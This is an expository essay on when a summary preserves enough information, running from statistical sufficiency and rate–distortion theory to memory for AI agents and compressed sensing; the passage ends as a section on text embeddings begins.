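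A reader with only the summary may also be unable to tell that the model is wrong. Fifty heads followed by fifty tails gives the same count as fifty of each in a well-mixed order, and only the discarded order would show that the tosses were not independent. Fisher urged researchers to record their data in full, however they later analyzed them, because the full data are needed to find out which distribution they follow.

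### The smallest sufficient summary

The full source is always sufficient, so a sufficient summary need not be short. A sufficient summary is *minimal* if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary, with exceptions of probability zero allowed for continuous data. For three independent tosses, the result of the first toss together with the number of heads in the other two is sufficient for the bias. This pair is not minimal, because the total number of heads is also sufficient and the first toss cannot be recovered from it. The total is minimal, and so is the number of tails, which sorts the sequences into the same fibres.

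Comparing the coin sequences two at a time gives the minimal summary. Two sequences belong in the same fibre exactly when the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every $\theta$. For HHT and HTH the ratio is always 1. For HHT and HTT it is $\theta/(1-\theta)$, so merging them would discard evidence about the bias. Repeating this for every pair gives the four fibres of the head count.

Cavalcante and Patriota show that the same rule does not hold in general for continuous measurements, although many textbooks state it. A single point on a continuous scale has probability zero, so changing the density there does not change any probabilities. They start with ordinary normal measurements and, for each value of $\theta$, set the density to zero at one point, choosing the points so that every possible data set gets a zero for some $\theta$. Then no two different data sets have a constant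 ratio, and the rule wrongly implies that a minimal summary must keep everything. The sum of the measurements is still sufficient, since no probability has changed. Their corrected method starts from a summary already known to be sufficient and compares densities only at a countable list of parameter values.

Even a minimal summary can be long. Cavalcante and Patriota consider independent measurements from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about zero. The minimal sufficient summary is the sorted list of the measurements' absolute values, so a thousand measurements still require a thousand numbers.

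### Why fixed-size summaries are sufficient only for special families

The head count is a single number however many times someone tosses the coin. The sum and the sum of squares are sufficient for the mean and spread of any number of normal measurements. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem identifies the models that have a sufficient summary of fixed size, however much data there is. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, about a year before E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman published theirs.

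The theorem has several conditions. The observations must be independent and come from the same distribution, the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter, and the densities and the summary must be smooth. Under these conditions, a sufficient summary can stay the same size as the number of observations grows only if the distributions form an *exponential family*:

$$p_\theta(x)=h(x)\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(\theta)f_i(x)-A(\theta)\Big)$$

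Here $k$ is a fixed number and $A(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) gives the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution and the distribution of a single coin toss as examples. The probability of independent observations is the product of their probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The data therefore affect the comparison between values of $\theta$ only through the totals of $f_1,\dots,f_k$, so those $k$ totals are sufficient.

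The proof in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, an online essay, helps to explain why other families fail. Each observation has a curve showing how strongly it favours each value of $\theta$ over some reference value. The curves of independent observations add up, and a sufficient summary has to determine the total. If all the curves are mixtures of the same few basic shapes, the summary only needs to record how much of each shape the total contains. If new observations keep adding new shapes, the total can vary in more ways than a fixed set of numbers can describe.

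The coin has only two curves, one for heads and one for tails. In Fisher's example of lines hitting a wall, a crossing at $x$ contributes a curve of the form $-\log(1+(x-\theta)^2)$, which peaks at $x$. Crossings at different places give curves with different peaks, and no fixed set of shapes can produce them all. A sufficient summary must therefore keep the position of every crossing and can drop only their order.

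The theorem needs the condition about the range of values. If measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown maximum $\theta$, the largest one is sufficient for $\theta$, even though these distributions are not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* finds that Jeffreys's version of the theorem is false because it omits this condition.

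Smoothness matters because a single number can hold any amount of detail. Alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, which stores both, and the same method works for a thousand measurements. Counting the numbers in a summary is informative only if such tricks are excluded. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) reports that Pitman and Koopman assumed a density differentiable in both the observation and the parameter.

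*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* relaxes the independence assumption, extending the result to data in which each observation depends directly on only a few others. Most observations must still follow the exponential form, but a limited number can be exceptions.

The theorem matters in practice for *approximate Bayesian computation*, a method for models whose probabilities are too hard to calculate. The user simulates data with many parameter values and keeps the values that produce summaries close to the summary of the real data. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* notes that exponential families generally do not need this method, because their probabilities can be calculated. For the models that do need it, the theorem strongly suggests that no short sufficient summary exists, so a short summary will probably lose some evidence.

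### What counts as a good answer

A summary that meets Fisher's condition is enough for any purpose that concerns the parameter. The reader can use it to generate new data with the same probabilities as the original data, then use the new data for any decision she would have based on the original. A reader with a narrower purpose may need less information than such a summary contains.

Suppose one coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and another lands tails three-quarters of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it three times.

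| Number of heads | Probability that the coin favours heads | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Favours tails |
| 1 | 25% | Favours tails |
| 2 | 75% | Favours heads |
| 3 | 96% | Favours heads |

To guess which coin was flipped, a reader needs to know only whether heads outnumbered tails. The guess is right 84% of the time, and knowing the full count would not improve it. But the majority is not sufficient for reporting the probability that the guess is right. After a majority of heads, that probability is either 75% or 96%, depending on the count, and a reader who knows only the majority has to report 84% in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is 0.63 bits given the majority and 0.55 bits given the count.

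Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, builds a general theory around this difference. A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each combination of answer and truth, and has nothing to do with the loss of information. The *best action* for a source is the answer with the lowest expected penalty. A summary is *Bayes-sufficient* if a reader who has only the summary can always choose a best action. Different loss functions require a summary to preserve different things:

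| Penalty | What the summary must determine |
|---|---|
| 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one | The most probable answer |
| Squared distance from the true number | The expected value |
| Squared error of a probability given for a yes-or-no outcome | The probability of "yes" |
| Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer (*log loss*) | The probability of every answer |

If each source has only one best action, we can group the sources by that action. A summary is then Bayes-sufficient exactly when each of its fibres lies within one group, and it is minimal when its fibres are the groups themselves. If some sources have several best actions, each fibre must have an action that is best for every source in it.

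Changing the penalty can change the groups even if the reader still chooses between the same two answers. Suppose the penalty for wrongly saying "favours heads" is ten times the penalty for wrongly saying "favours tails". The reader should then say "favours heads" only if the probability that the coin favours heads is above 10/11, or about 91%, which happens only after three heads. The summary must now separate three heads from two, so the majority is no longer sufficient.

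Sevetlidis tests the theory on an artificial problem with a yes-or-no outcome. Each case has one of two signs and one of five levels. With a positive sign, the probability of "yes" is 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%, depending on the level, and with a negative sign these are the probabilities of "no". The sign alone is sufficient for the best guess of the outcome, which is wrong 25% of the time with or without the level. Predicting the probability also requires the level, and discarding it raises the log loss from 0.73 to 0.81 bits.

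He then trained neural networks on noisy observations of the same cases and used *probes*, small separate classifiers, to read the networks' internal activations. Probes could read the sign almost perfectly in every trained network. In networks with a narrow internal layer that had learned only to classify, probes identified the level 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For narrow networks trained to predict the probability, the figure was 28%. A wider layer also let the classifying networks keep detail that the task did not require, and probes identified the level in them 31% of the time. These results fit the theory, but as Sevetlidis points out, a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that the probe cannot read.

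Training on a coarse question can produce a summary that keeps more detail than the question needs. In a second experiment, Sevetlidis trained networks to name the biological family of organisms in photographs, again with a narrow internal layer. The networks still kept some information about species. Given the correct family, a probe could identify the species 37% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance.

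*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that when the best action is unique, the least information a Bayes-sufficient summary can carry about the source is the entropy of that action. In the paper's example, the source is a random integer from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant binary digits, 19 bits in all. The correct label depends on whether the integer is at least 4, but noise flips the label 20% of the time for even integers and 10% for odd ones. Making the best guess of the label requires 1 bit, for whether the integer is at least 4. Giving the probability of each label requires a second bit, for whether the integer is odd or even, because the noise rate depends on it.

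Preserving all the information about an answer is therefore safe but often wasteful. Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, prove that a weaker condition is enough to reach the lowest possible error rate. The best guess based on the full source must add no information about the answer beyond what the summary already provides. The majority of three tosses meets this condition for the two coins, even though it carries less information about them than the count does.

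### Whether this makes loss subjective

A summary is lossy when at least two possible sources share it, regardless of what the reader wants to know. The count "two heads" is therefore lossy even for someone who cares only about the majority. The reader's purpose determines whether the missing detail matters, so the same summary can be sufficient for one reader and insufficient for another.

Sufficiency depends on the question, the model and the loss function, but once these are fixed, whether a summary is sufficient is a matter of fact. For example, anyone can check that the ratio of the probability of HHT to that of HTH is always 1 for independent tosses and $r/(1-r)$ when each toss repeats the previous one with probability $r$.

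Fisher discussed a disagreement among statisticians who studied whether vaccinated and unvaccinated patients recovered from smallpox. Some treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant to the inquiry, while others dismissed it. He was not surprised that this led to small differences in method. The two sides could agree on what a table of patients preserved and still disagree about which parts of it they needed.

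A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the model and may choose badly. Fisher left this choice to the practical statistician, but he wanted an objective test of how well the model fits the data. Someone who has kept only the number of heads cannot test whether the tosses were independent, so a correct calculation may give false assurance about a real coin. Bayes sufficiency has a similar problem, since it depends on the true probabilities, which people usually have to estimate. Sevetlidis's theorems assume that these probabilities are given, and he leaves the effects of limited data to future work. People can therefore be wrong about whether a summary is sufficient, so sufficiency is not just a matter of opinion. But they have to say what the summary is supposed to be sufficient for. Nobody can check a claim that some minutes contain "everything important" until someone says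 which decisions the minutes are meant to support.

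## Choosing a summary before the question is known

Someone taking the minutes of a meeting has to decide what to write down before anyone asks about the meeting. If she can list the questions that might come up, a simple count gives the length of the shortest minutes that answer them all. Without a list, she can only compare one possible set of minutes with another, and often neither is better for every question. She can also shorten the minutes by accepting some wrong answers.

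### One summary for several questions

Take a fixed list of questions, and put two sources in the same *class* if every question on the list has the same answer for both. Let $N$ be the number of classes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* proves that a summary of $m$ bits can answer every question on the list correctly exactly when

$$m\ge\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

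Two sources in different classes have different answers to at least one question, so by the two-source argument they cannot share a summary. Each class therefore needs at least one summary of its own, and $m$ bits can form only $2^m$ different summaries. One summary per class is also enough, because the writer can give each class its own code and the reader can look up the answers for that class in a table. The smallest adequate summary therefore identifies only the class. Randomness cannot make it smaller, since any summary that two classes sometimes share will sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

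For three coin tosses, the count depends on the list:

| Questions on the list | Classes | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did heads outnumber tails? | 2 | 1 |
| Did heads outnumber tails, and was the number of heads odd or even? | 4 | 2 |
| How did each of the three tosses land? | 8 | 3 |

Each of the four classes in the middle row contains all the outcomes with a particular head count, so the head count is the smallest summary that is enough to answer both questions.

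Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, show how the size of the smallest summary depends on the list of questions. Each question divides the sources into groups that share an answer, and applying all these divisions at once gives the classes. A new question can split a class but can never merge two, so it never makes the smallest summary smaller. It can also leave its size unchanged. For example, if the list already includes how each of the first two tosses landed, adding "did they match?" leaves the same four classes.

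Liu and colleagues also warn against judging a summary by its length. A summary needs enough bits, but those bits must also record the distinctions the question depends on. The results of the first two tosses take 2 bits, just like the head count. But they are the same for HHH, which has an odd number of heads, and HHT, which has an even number, so they are not enough to settle the odd-or-even question.

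If a source contains $n$ independent yes-or-no facts and someone may ask about any of them, no two different sources agree on every question. The possible sources therefore fall into $2^n$ classes, and the summary needs $n$ bits. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* applies this to a diary that grows without limit. No summary of fixed size can answer every question about such a diary. The result depends on what counts as a correct answer, though. If "unresolved" is the correct answer to every question, all diaries fall into one class and an empty summary is enough.

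Liu and colleagues calculate that a summary that ignores the order of $n$ different items discards $\log_2(n!)$ bits if all $n!$ orders are equally likely. For example, minutes that list ten decisions alphabetically lose about 21.8 bits about the order in which the meeting made them. The loss matters only if someone later asks about that order.

### What it is worth to know the question first

A writer who knows the question can leave out everything that isn't needed to answer it. If she knows which of the three coin tosses someone will ask about, she needs to pass on only 1 bit instead of 3. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (Ivry, 2026) proves that when a recording is compressed before a model answers questions about it, the best summary made knowing the question never needs more information than the best one made without knowing it.

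Suppose a recording contains one of eight equally likely speakers and, independently, one of four equally likely moods. Identifying the speaker takes 3 bits and identifying the mood takes 2. A summary written before the question is known must hold all 5 bits to be able to answer either one. If the two questions are equally likely, a summary written after the question is known needs 2.5 bits on average.

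Ivry cautions that a real system may not achieve this saving. Two questions may depend on the same part of the recording, so knowing the question makes little difference. The compressor may hardly change what it keeps when it knows the question, or the model may be unable to use what was kept. The theorem compares the best possible compressors and readers, and a trained system may be far from either.

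A writer who keeps the source available can also wait for the question before choosing what to report. Liu and colleagues note that naming one of 1,000 yes-or-no facts and receiving its value takes 11 bits, whereas a standalone summary of all the facts takes 1,000 bits.

### When one summary is better for every question

Without a list of questions, a writer can still prefer one summary to another if it is at least as good whatever anyone asks. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when this happens. His answer uses the idea of a *garbling*. A summary $T$ is a garbling of $S$ if someone who has only $S$ could produce $T$ from it, either by a fixed rule or with the help of private coin tosses. In symbols, there must be probabilities $g(t|s)$ such that, for every source $x$,

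$$p(t|x)=\sum_s g(t|s)\,p(s|x)$$

Blackwell's theorem states that a summary $S$ is at least as good as a summary $T$ for every question, every set of prior probabilities and every way of scoring answers if and only if $T$ is a garbling of $S$.

If $T$ is a garbling of $S$, a reader with $S$ can produce $T$ and then answer as the best reader of $T$ would, so $S$ is never worse than $T$.

The converse follows from a geometric argument. Suppose $T$ is not a garbling of $S$. Each garbling of $S$ can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities $p(t|x)$. These points form a convex set, because choosing at random between two garblings produces another garbling. $T$ lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates it from all of them. The equation of the surface assigns a weight $w(x,t)$ to each pair of a source and a summary. These weights define a task in which all sources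 are equally likely and a reader scores $w(x,t)$ for answering $t$ when the source is $x$. A reader who has $T$ and repeats it scores higher on average than any reader of $S$ could, so $T$ is better for at least one task.

Noisy lines give a simple example of a ranking. A line that reverses 1% of digits is at least as good for every purpose as one that reverses 5%, because anyone who receives digits from the better line can imitate the worse one by reversing about 4.1% of them at random.

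When neither summary is random, $T$ is a garbling of $S$ exactly when each fibre of $S$ lies inside a fibre of $T$. Neither the number of heads nor the result of the first toss is a garbling of the other, because neither determines the other. For example, HHT and HTT both begin with heads but have different numbers of heads.

Neither summary is better for every question, even though the count carries 1.81 bits about the sequence and the first toss carries only 1. If someone asks whether heads outnumbered tails, the count gives the right answer every time and the first toss gives it 75% of the time. If someone asks about the first toss, these success rates are reversed.

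Two summaries can carry the same number of bits about the same fact without either being better for every use. In the discussion of Bayes error, the noisy line was better than the mostly silent messenger for someone who has to guess. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses ten, and the reader may decline to answer. With the line, every answer has an 18.4% chance of being wrong, which is too risky, so the reader does best by always declining and scores zero. With the messenger, the reader answers only when certain, which is 31% of the time, and earns 0.31 points on average.

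### Measuring how far one summary falls short

A failed ranking may involve a large shortfall or a trivial one. Lucien Le Cam, who also gave his name to the two-point method, proposed a measure of the difference. The *deficiency* of $S$ relative to $T$ is how far the best garbling of $S$ remains from $T$ for the least favourable source:

$$\delta(S,T)=\min_g\max_x\ TV\big(g(S),\,T\mid x\big)$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance between the two summaries when the source is $x$. The deficiency is zero exactly when $T$ is a garbling of $S$. If scores range from 0 to 1, a reader with $S$ can always come within $\delta(S,T)$ of the average score of a reader with $T$.

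Someone who knows only the head count and tries to imitate a report of the first toss has a worst-case error rate of at least 1/2, even if she answers at random. The deficiency of the count relative to the first toss is therefore 1/2. In the other direction, someone who knows only that the first toss was heads must imitate a count that could be 1, 2 or 3. She does best by choosing each with probability 1/3, which gives a deficiency of 2/3.

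Le Cam's measure covers every possible question, so a single question that nobody will ask can make it large. Ivry compares the summary with the full source only on a stated list of questions. For each question, Ivry calculates how much using the summary instead of the source raises the lowest possible average penalty, then takes the largest increase on the list. Ivry proves that this equals a deficiency restricted to those questions.

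For the four questions about three tosses discussed earlier, the head count raises the Bayes error by 0, 0, 25 and 50 percentage points, an average of about 19. Ivry uses the largest increase, here 50 points, because an average can hide serious damage to one kind of question. Such hidden damage appeared in experiments with four audio models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, so Ivry also recommends checking narrow groups of questions. A broad group of questions about speech might pass because results are good for questions about the words, even though they are poor for questions about tone of voice.

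These experiments measure how compressing a recording changes a given model's performance, which is slightly different from the deficiency. The model may do worse because the recording lost information or because the model is poor at using the compressed form. A model can even do better after compression, although the best possible reader never could.

### Allowing some wrong answers

The class count assumes that every answer must be right. Shannon's *rate–distortion function* gives the cost when some errors are acceptable. *Rate* means the number of bits the summary carries about the source, and *distortion* is the average penalty for errors in the reader's reconstruction. If $\hat X$ is the reconstruction and $d(x,\hat x)$ the penalty, then

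$$R(D)=\min_{\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)]\,\le\, D}\ I(X;\hat X)$$

For a long run of fair coin tosses, let the distortion be the proportion of tosses that the reader gets wrong. The function is then

$$R(D)=1-h(D)\qquad\text{for }0\le D\le\tfrac12$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as in Fano's inequality.

Fano's inequality shows that the rate cannot be lower than $1-h(D)$ bits per toss. If the reader gets a toss wrong with probability $D$, at most $h(D)$ bits of uncertainty remain about it, so the reconstruction must carry at least $1-h(D)$ of the original 1 bit. The same limit applies when $D$ is the average error probability over many tosses, because the maximum possible uncertainty is greatest when errors are spread evenly across the tosses.

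Counting shows how a writer can approach the limit. There are $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ tosses, and roughly $2^{nh(D)}$ of them differ from a given sequence in at most a fraction $D$ of places. A list of about $2^{n(1-h(D))}$ well-spread sequences could therefore include one within that distance of nearly every possible sequence. The writer and the reader agree on the list in advance, and the writer's summary is the position of the closest entry, which takes about $n(1-h(D))$ bits. Shannon showed that, for large $n$, a randomly chosen list with slightly more entries almost certainly works.

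A simpler method is to store some tosses exactly and leave the reader to guess the rest. The table compares this method's error rate with the lowest possible error rate.

| Bits per toss | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate if some tosses are exact and the rest guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

At half a bit per toss, about 11% of the tosses must come out wrong, whatever the writer and the reader do.

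The *Hamming code* is a list of 16 sequences of seven coin tosses. Each of the 128 possible sequences is either on the list or differs from exactly one entry in a single toss. A summary that names the closest entry takes 4 bits, and the reader gets at most one of the seven tosses wrong, with an average error rate of 12.5%. Storing four tosses exactly and guessing the other three also takes 4 bits but gives an average error rate of 21%. The lowest possible error rate at 4 bits per seven tosses is 8.8%, which only codes for much longer sequences can approach.

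Storing the nearest Hamming sequence gives a lower error rate, but the reader cannot be certain of any toss, whereas storing four exact tosses makes those four certain. The better method therefore depends on whether a few certain answers are worth more than a lower error rate overall.

Randomness can help here, though it is useless for exact answers. A writer might report a coin toss correctly half the time and otherwise leave a blank. This conveys half a bit per toss on average, and a reader who guesses the blanks gets 25% of the tosses wrong. If the writer instead reports every toss but reverses a random 11% of the results without marking which, she still conveys half a bit per toss, and the reader gets only 11% wrong. Each report still takes one binary digit to write down, so she saves storage only by encoding many tosses together.

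Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, prove that adding randomness to a summary helps in many statistical problems. They measure distortion by how far the reader's probabilities for an unknown parameter are from those the full data would give. If no observation can rule out any value of the parameter, then at every positive rate too low to preserve these probabilities exactly, some random summary beats every non-random one. It also beats choosing at random among non-random summaries and telling the reader which was chosen. For normally distributed measurements with a known spread, the best summary is the average plus deliberate noise. This advantage depends on measuring the limit in bits of mutual information. If the limit is instead on how many different values the summary can take, a non-random summary is at least as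 good.

The head count is a sufficient summary of the coin tosses and remains a single number as they accumulate, but writing it down takes more and more digits. Bansal and colleagues show that a summary needs about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, apart from a constant, to keep the distortion below a fixed limit after $n$ tosses. Each fourfold increase in the number of tosses therefore adds about one bit.

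Shannon's method for long sequences requires the writer to see the whole sequence before choosing a summary, but someone who keeps a running summary has to update it as each event arrives. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, consider a memory that tracks many items, each in one of six equally likely states, with only half the bits needed to record them all. Tracking half the items exactly and ignoring the others leaves 42% of the items wrong. The rate–distortion bound allows an error rate as low as 23%, but they do not know whether any running summary can beat the simple method.

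### The information bottleneck

Rate–distortion theory requires someone to choose the penalty for each error. With three tosses this is easy, but it is hard to assign a penalty to every way in which minutes can misrepresent a meeting. Naftali Tishby and colleagues suggested naming a target instead, such as the decision the minutes will have to support. Their *information bottleneck* looks for a summary that carries as much information as possible about the target for each bit it carries about the source. If $Q$ is the target, the summary minimises

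$$I(X;S)-\beta\, I(S;Q)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the most bits we would add to the summary to gain one more bit of information about the target. A small $\beta$ favours short summaries, and a large one favours informative ones.

For example, suppose someone picks one of the two earlier coins, one favouring heads and the other tails, and tosses it three times. The target is which coin they tossed. Recording whether heads outnumbered tails takes 1 bit and gives 0.375 bits of information about the target. Recording the full head count takes 1.99 bits and gives 0.446. The second bit therefore adds only about 0.07 bits of information about the target, so it is worth keeping only if $\beta$ is above about 14.

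Bansal and colleagues show that their statistical problem is an information bottleneck with the parameter as the target. Their distortion equals the information about the parameter that the summary loses. The bottleneck penalizes the loss of information about the target, so there is no need to define a separate penalty.

However, someone still has to choose the target. A summary made for determining whether heads outnumbered tails may be useless for the odd-or-even question. Increasing $\beta$ does not help, because the bottleneck objective rewards only information relevant to the target.

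*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to running summaries of text. One language model rewrites a summary each time it reads something new, within a fixed limit on *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Another model has to act on the summary. During training, a scoring model receives the target, such as the answers to later questions about a scientific paper. It rewards a summary for making the target more probable than it would be without the summary.

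This reward alone could encourage plausible but invented details that happen to match the target. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a reward for summaries that depend closely on the previous summary and the newly read text. They report better factual accuracy and task results than several other training methods, on scientific reading and on conversations. Each rewriting step sees only the old summary and the new text, so a detail left out once is lost unless the source repeats it. The training relied on examples with known targets, so these results do not show how the method would handle unanticipated questions.

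### Memory for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often with a language model choosing the actions. Its records may become too long to reread at every step, so many agents keep summaries. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, written by staff of the memory company xmemory, points out that summaries tend to preserve the main story. Later questions often concern details that seemed unimportant, such as an exact value, a unit or a rejected option.

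Guo and Guo designed a test in which the classes can be counted exactly. Each log records events that grant, withdraw or restore a computer service's permission to write to a resource such as a database. Some permissions expire, some come from group membership, and some resources accept changes only at certain times. The question is whether a particular service may write to a particular resource now. A program replays the log to find the correct answer. Guo and Guo wrote the logs in pairs that differ only in the order of the decisive events or in one detail, which reverses the correct answer. A model whose answers don't depend on this difference therefore scores 50%.

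Six services and four resources make 24 possible questions. If the log were complete, a summary could list the answers in 24 bits. A running summary needs more, because later events may change the answers. Each instruction comes from an authority of one of three ranks, and a lower rank cannot overrule a higher one. Two services may both have permission now, but a later withdrawal by a low-ranked authority would affect only the one whose permission came from a low rank. The summary must therefore record the rank behind each permission, even though none of the 24 questions is about rank.

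Without expiry dates, each pair of a service and a resource has six possible states, and there are 48 further yes-or-no facts about groups and permitted times. The class count gives

$$\log_2\!\big(6^{24}\cdot2^{48}\big)\approx110\text{ bits}$$

With expiry dates, the minimum rises to between 269 and 281 bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits, so the smallest exact summary would fit in 7 to 17 tokens. The log of 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens.

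No language model in the study could use a summary that short. Guo and Guo tested two ways of writing the state in ordinary language, and both took about 20 tokens per *component* (a single permission record or one of the other facts). Twenty tokens could in principle carry about 340 bits, while a component needs only a few. A more compact notation took about 10.5 tokens per component, but models read it less reliably. Guo and Guo stress that these figures apply only to the wordings they tried, and that a shorter readable wording may exist. Every memory they tested had room for at least 64 tokens, so the theoretical minimum did not explain any of the failures.

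One failure came from the choice of what to keep. Guo and Guo asked Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to keep a record of the current state in at most 256 tokens and rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events, the model's answers were no better than chance. The final records averaged only 171 tokens, but they mentioned the permission being asked about for just 8 of 80 logs. The model had dropped entries that seemed inactive and never restored them.

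Given one event line at a time, the same model correctly converted 35,743 of 35,744 lines into a structured form. Guo and Guo then had an ordinary program use these results to update the state. With the program's record, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80% of the questions correctly after 256 events, and two other models answered 84% and 89%. The program did better because it applied the exact rule for what each event changes.

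Some memory systems keep original lines instead of writing a summary, and choose them by how relevant they look. Guo and Guo prove a limit on this method when the choice ignores the order of events. Suppose a permission has been granted and then alternately withdrawn and restored, in $m$ events of equal rank, and the memory keeps $b$ lines. Swapping the last two events reverses the correct answer. Unless the memory keeps at least one of those two lines, it looks the same either way, and the two-source argument applies. The average error rate of any reader is therefore at least

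$$\frac12-\frac{b}{m-1}$$

With 5 lines kept from 101 events, this is 45%. Keeping the last line that actually changed each component would give no errors, provided the reader can apply the rules.

Mem0, a publicly available memory system, retrieves stored entries that resemble the question. In this test it found lines about the right resource but did not favour the latest ones. Two models scored 46% and 55% with Mem0, and 33 and 26 percentage points higher with the program's record cut to 512 tokens. After 256 events, a method that kept the whole log and selected the relevant lines once the question was known did about as well as the program.

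Running out of space did cause errors when Guo and Guo limited a memory to fewer components than the state contained. In one design, the memory had room for half the usual number of entries and discarded them at random. Each new entry could push out an old one, and the program then processed later events without it. Guo and Guo's model of forgetting predicted that this memory would keep 36% of a full memory's advantage over guessing after 64 events, 11% after 256 and 5% after 1,024. Across tests of such limited memories, predicted accuracy was on average within 2 percentage points of measured accuracy.

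A model can also fail when it has all the information. Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% when it read complete logs of 8 events and 48% when it read complete logs of 256. The much larger gpt-oss-120b still scored 95% at 256 events but fell to 87% at 1,024. It scored 99% at both lengths when it used the program's record instead. The complete logs left nothing out, so these errors came from reading them.

These results come from artificial logs with known rules, which make the correct state easy to define. Real conversations rarely have such rules, and nobody can count their classes as neatly. Guo and Guo also designed both the test and the method that did well on it, so they had a separate AI agent write a second test, about export shipments, without seeing their work. For both models they tried, accuracy from reading the complete log again fell to chance by the time the log reached 256 events, and the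 program's record again did better.

The second test also showed how much wording can matter. Its records gave the number of the last event at which each clearance was valid, and the model had to compare this with the current event's number. On questions about expiry, phi-4, another language model, scored 55%. Guo and Guo then changed the record to state whether each clearance was still in force or had expired. The model could already have worked this out by comparing the two numbers, but phi-4's score rose to 86%. Qwen2.5-14B stayed at 50% on the 11 pairs of logs that tested expiry after 256 events.

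## Prior knowledge, extra evidence and apparent recovery

Readers sometimes recover detail from a summary that looks far too small to contain it. Engineers rebuild some images exactly from a fraction of the usual measurements, and researchers have reconstructed whole sentences from the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare texts. Such recovery is possible when a premise of the two-source argument is false, so it does not contradict the argument: the reader knows something that rules out the other candidates, no two sources share the summary, or the reader gets more information about the source from elsewhere. If all the premises hold, any extra detail is a guess, even if it looks convincing.

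### Sparse signals

Suppose a reader knows that a list of eight numbers adds up to 5, and that if each number is multiplied by its position in the list, the results add up to 15. Infinitely many lists fit. The list could have 5 in third place, or 2.5 in both second and fourth place, with zeros everywhere else. But if the reader also knows that at most one number is not zero, only the first list fits. The sum gives that number, and dividing 15 by 5 gives its position.

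A signal is *sparse* if most of its values are zero, or become zero when it is rewritten in a suitable form. *Compressed sensing* recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Many signals fit the measurements, but knowing that the signal is sparse rules out all but one, so the measurements are not lossy for sparse signals.

A simple rule determines when this works. If two signals each have at most $k$ nonzero values, their difference has at most $2k$. If they also gave the same measurements, then measuring their difference would give zero, provided the measurements are weighted sums like the two above. Such measurements therefore identify every signal with at most $k$ nonzero values exactly when no signal with between 1 and $2k$ nonzero values measures as zero. In the list of eight numbers, $k=1$. A difference with values $a$ and $b$ in positions $i$ and $j$ would have to satisfy

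$$a+b=0\qquad ia+jb=0$$

The first equation gives $b=-a$, and the second then gives $(i-j)a=0$. Since the positions $i$ and $j$ are different, $a$ and $b$ must both be zero, so no two permitted lists have the same pair of sums.

Even when only one candidate fits, it can be hard to find, because a large image has too many possible patterns of zeros to check. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, proved that a much easier calculation usually gives the right answer. They considered a signal made of a few spikes, measured at randomly chosen frequencies. Among the signals that fit the measurements, their method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the signal has few enough spikes for the number of frequencies measured, the method recovers it exactly with a probability that approaches 1 as signals get longer.

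The method needs suitable measurements. It would fail on the list of eight numbers because the absolute values add up to 5 for both of the lists above. Measuring values one at a time also works poorly. If only one of 1,000 values is nonzero, reading 500 of them has a 50% chance of missing it. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* notes that measuring a signal in the form in which it is sparse requires essentially all the values. Frequency measurements work better for spikes because every spike affects every frequency.

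Images with few abrupt changes in brightness are sparse in a similar sense. *Compressive sensing* (2008) gives an example using the Logan–Shepp phantom, a standard medical test image, with frequencies measured along only 22 lines. Setting the unmeasured frequencies to zero produces many artefacts, while the sparse method reproduces the image exactly.

However, the method is reliable only if the signal is sparse. If the real list has 2.5 in second and fourth place, a reader who assumes a single nonzero number will report a 5 in third place and cannot detect the mistake from the two sums. Some violations can be detected. If the second sum were 17, the position would come out as 3.4, and the reader would know that the assumption was false.

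### Text embeddings

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Many organisations store embeddings for search, and some have assumed that embeddings keep a text's meaning but discard its wording. If so, many differently worded texts would share an embedding, and nobody could recover the original wording from it.

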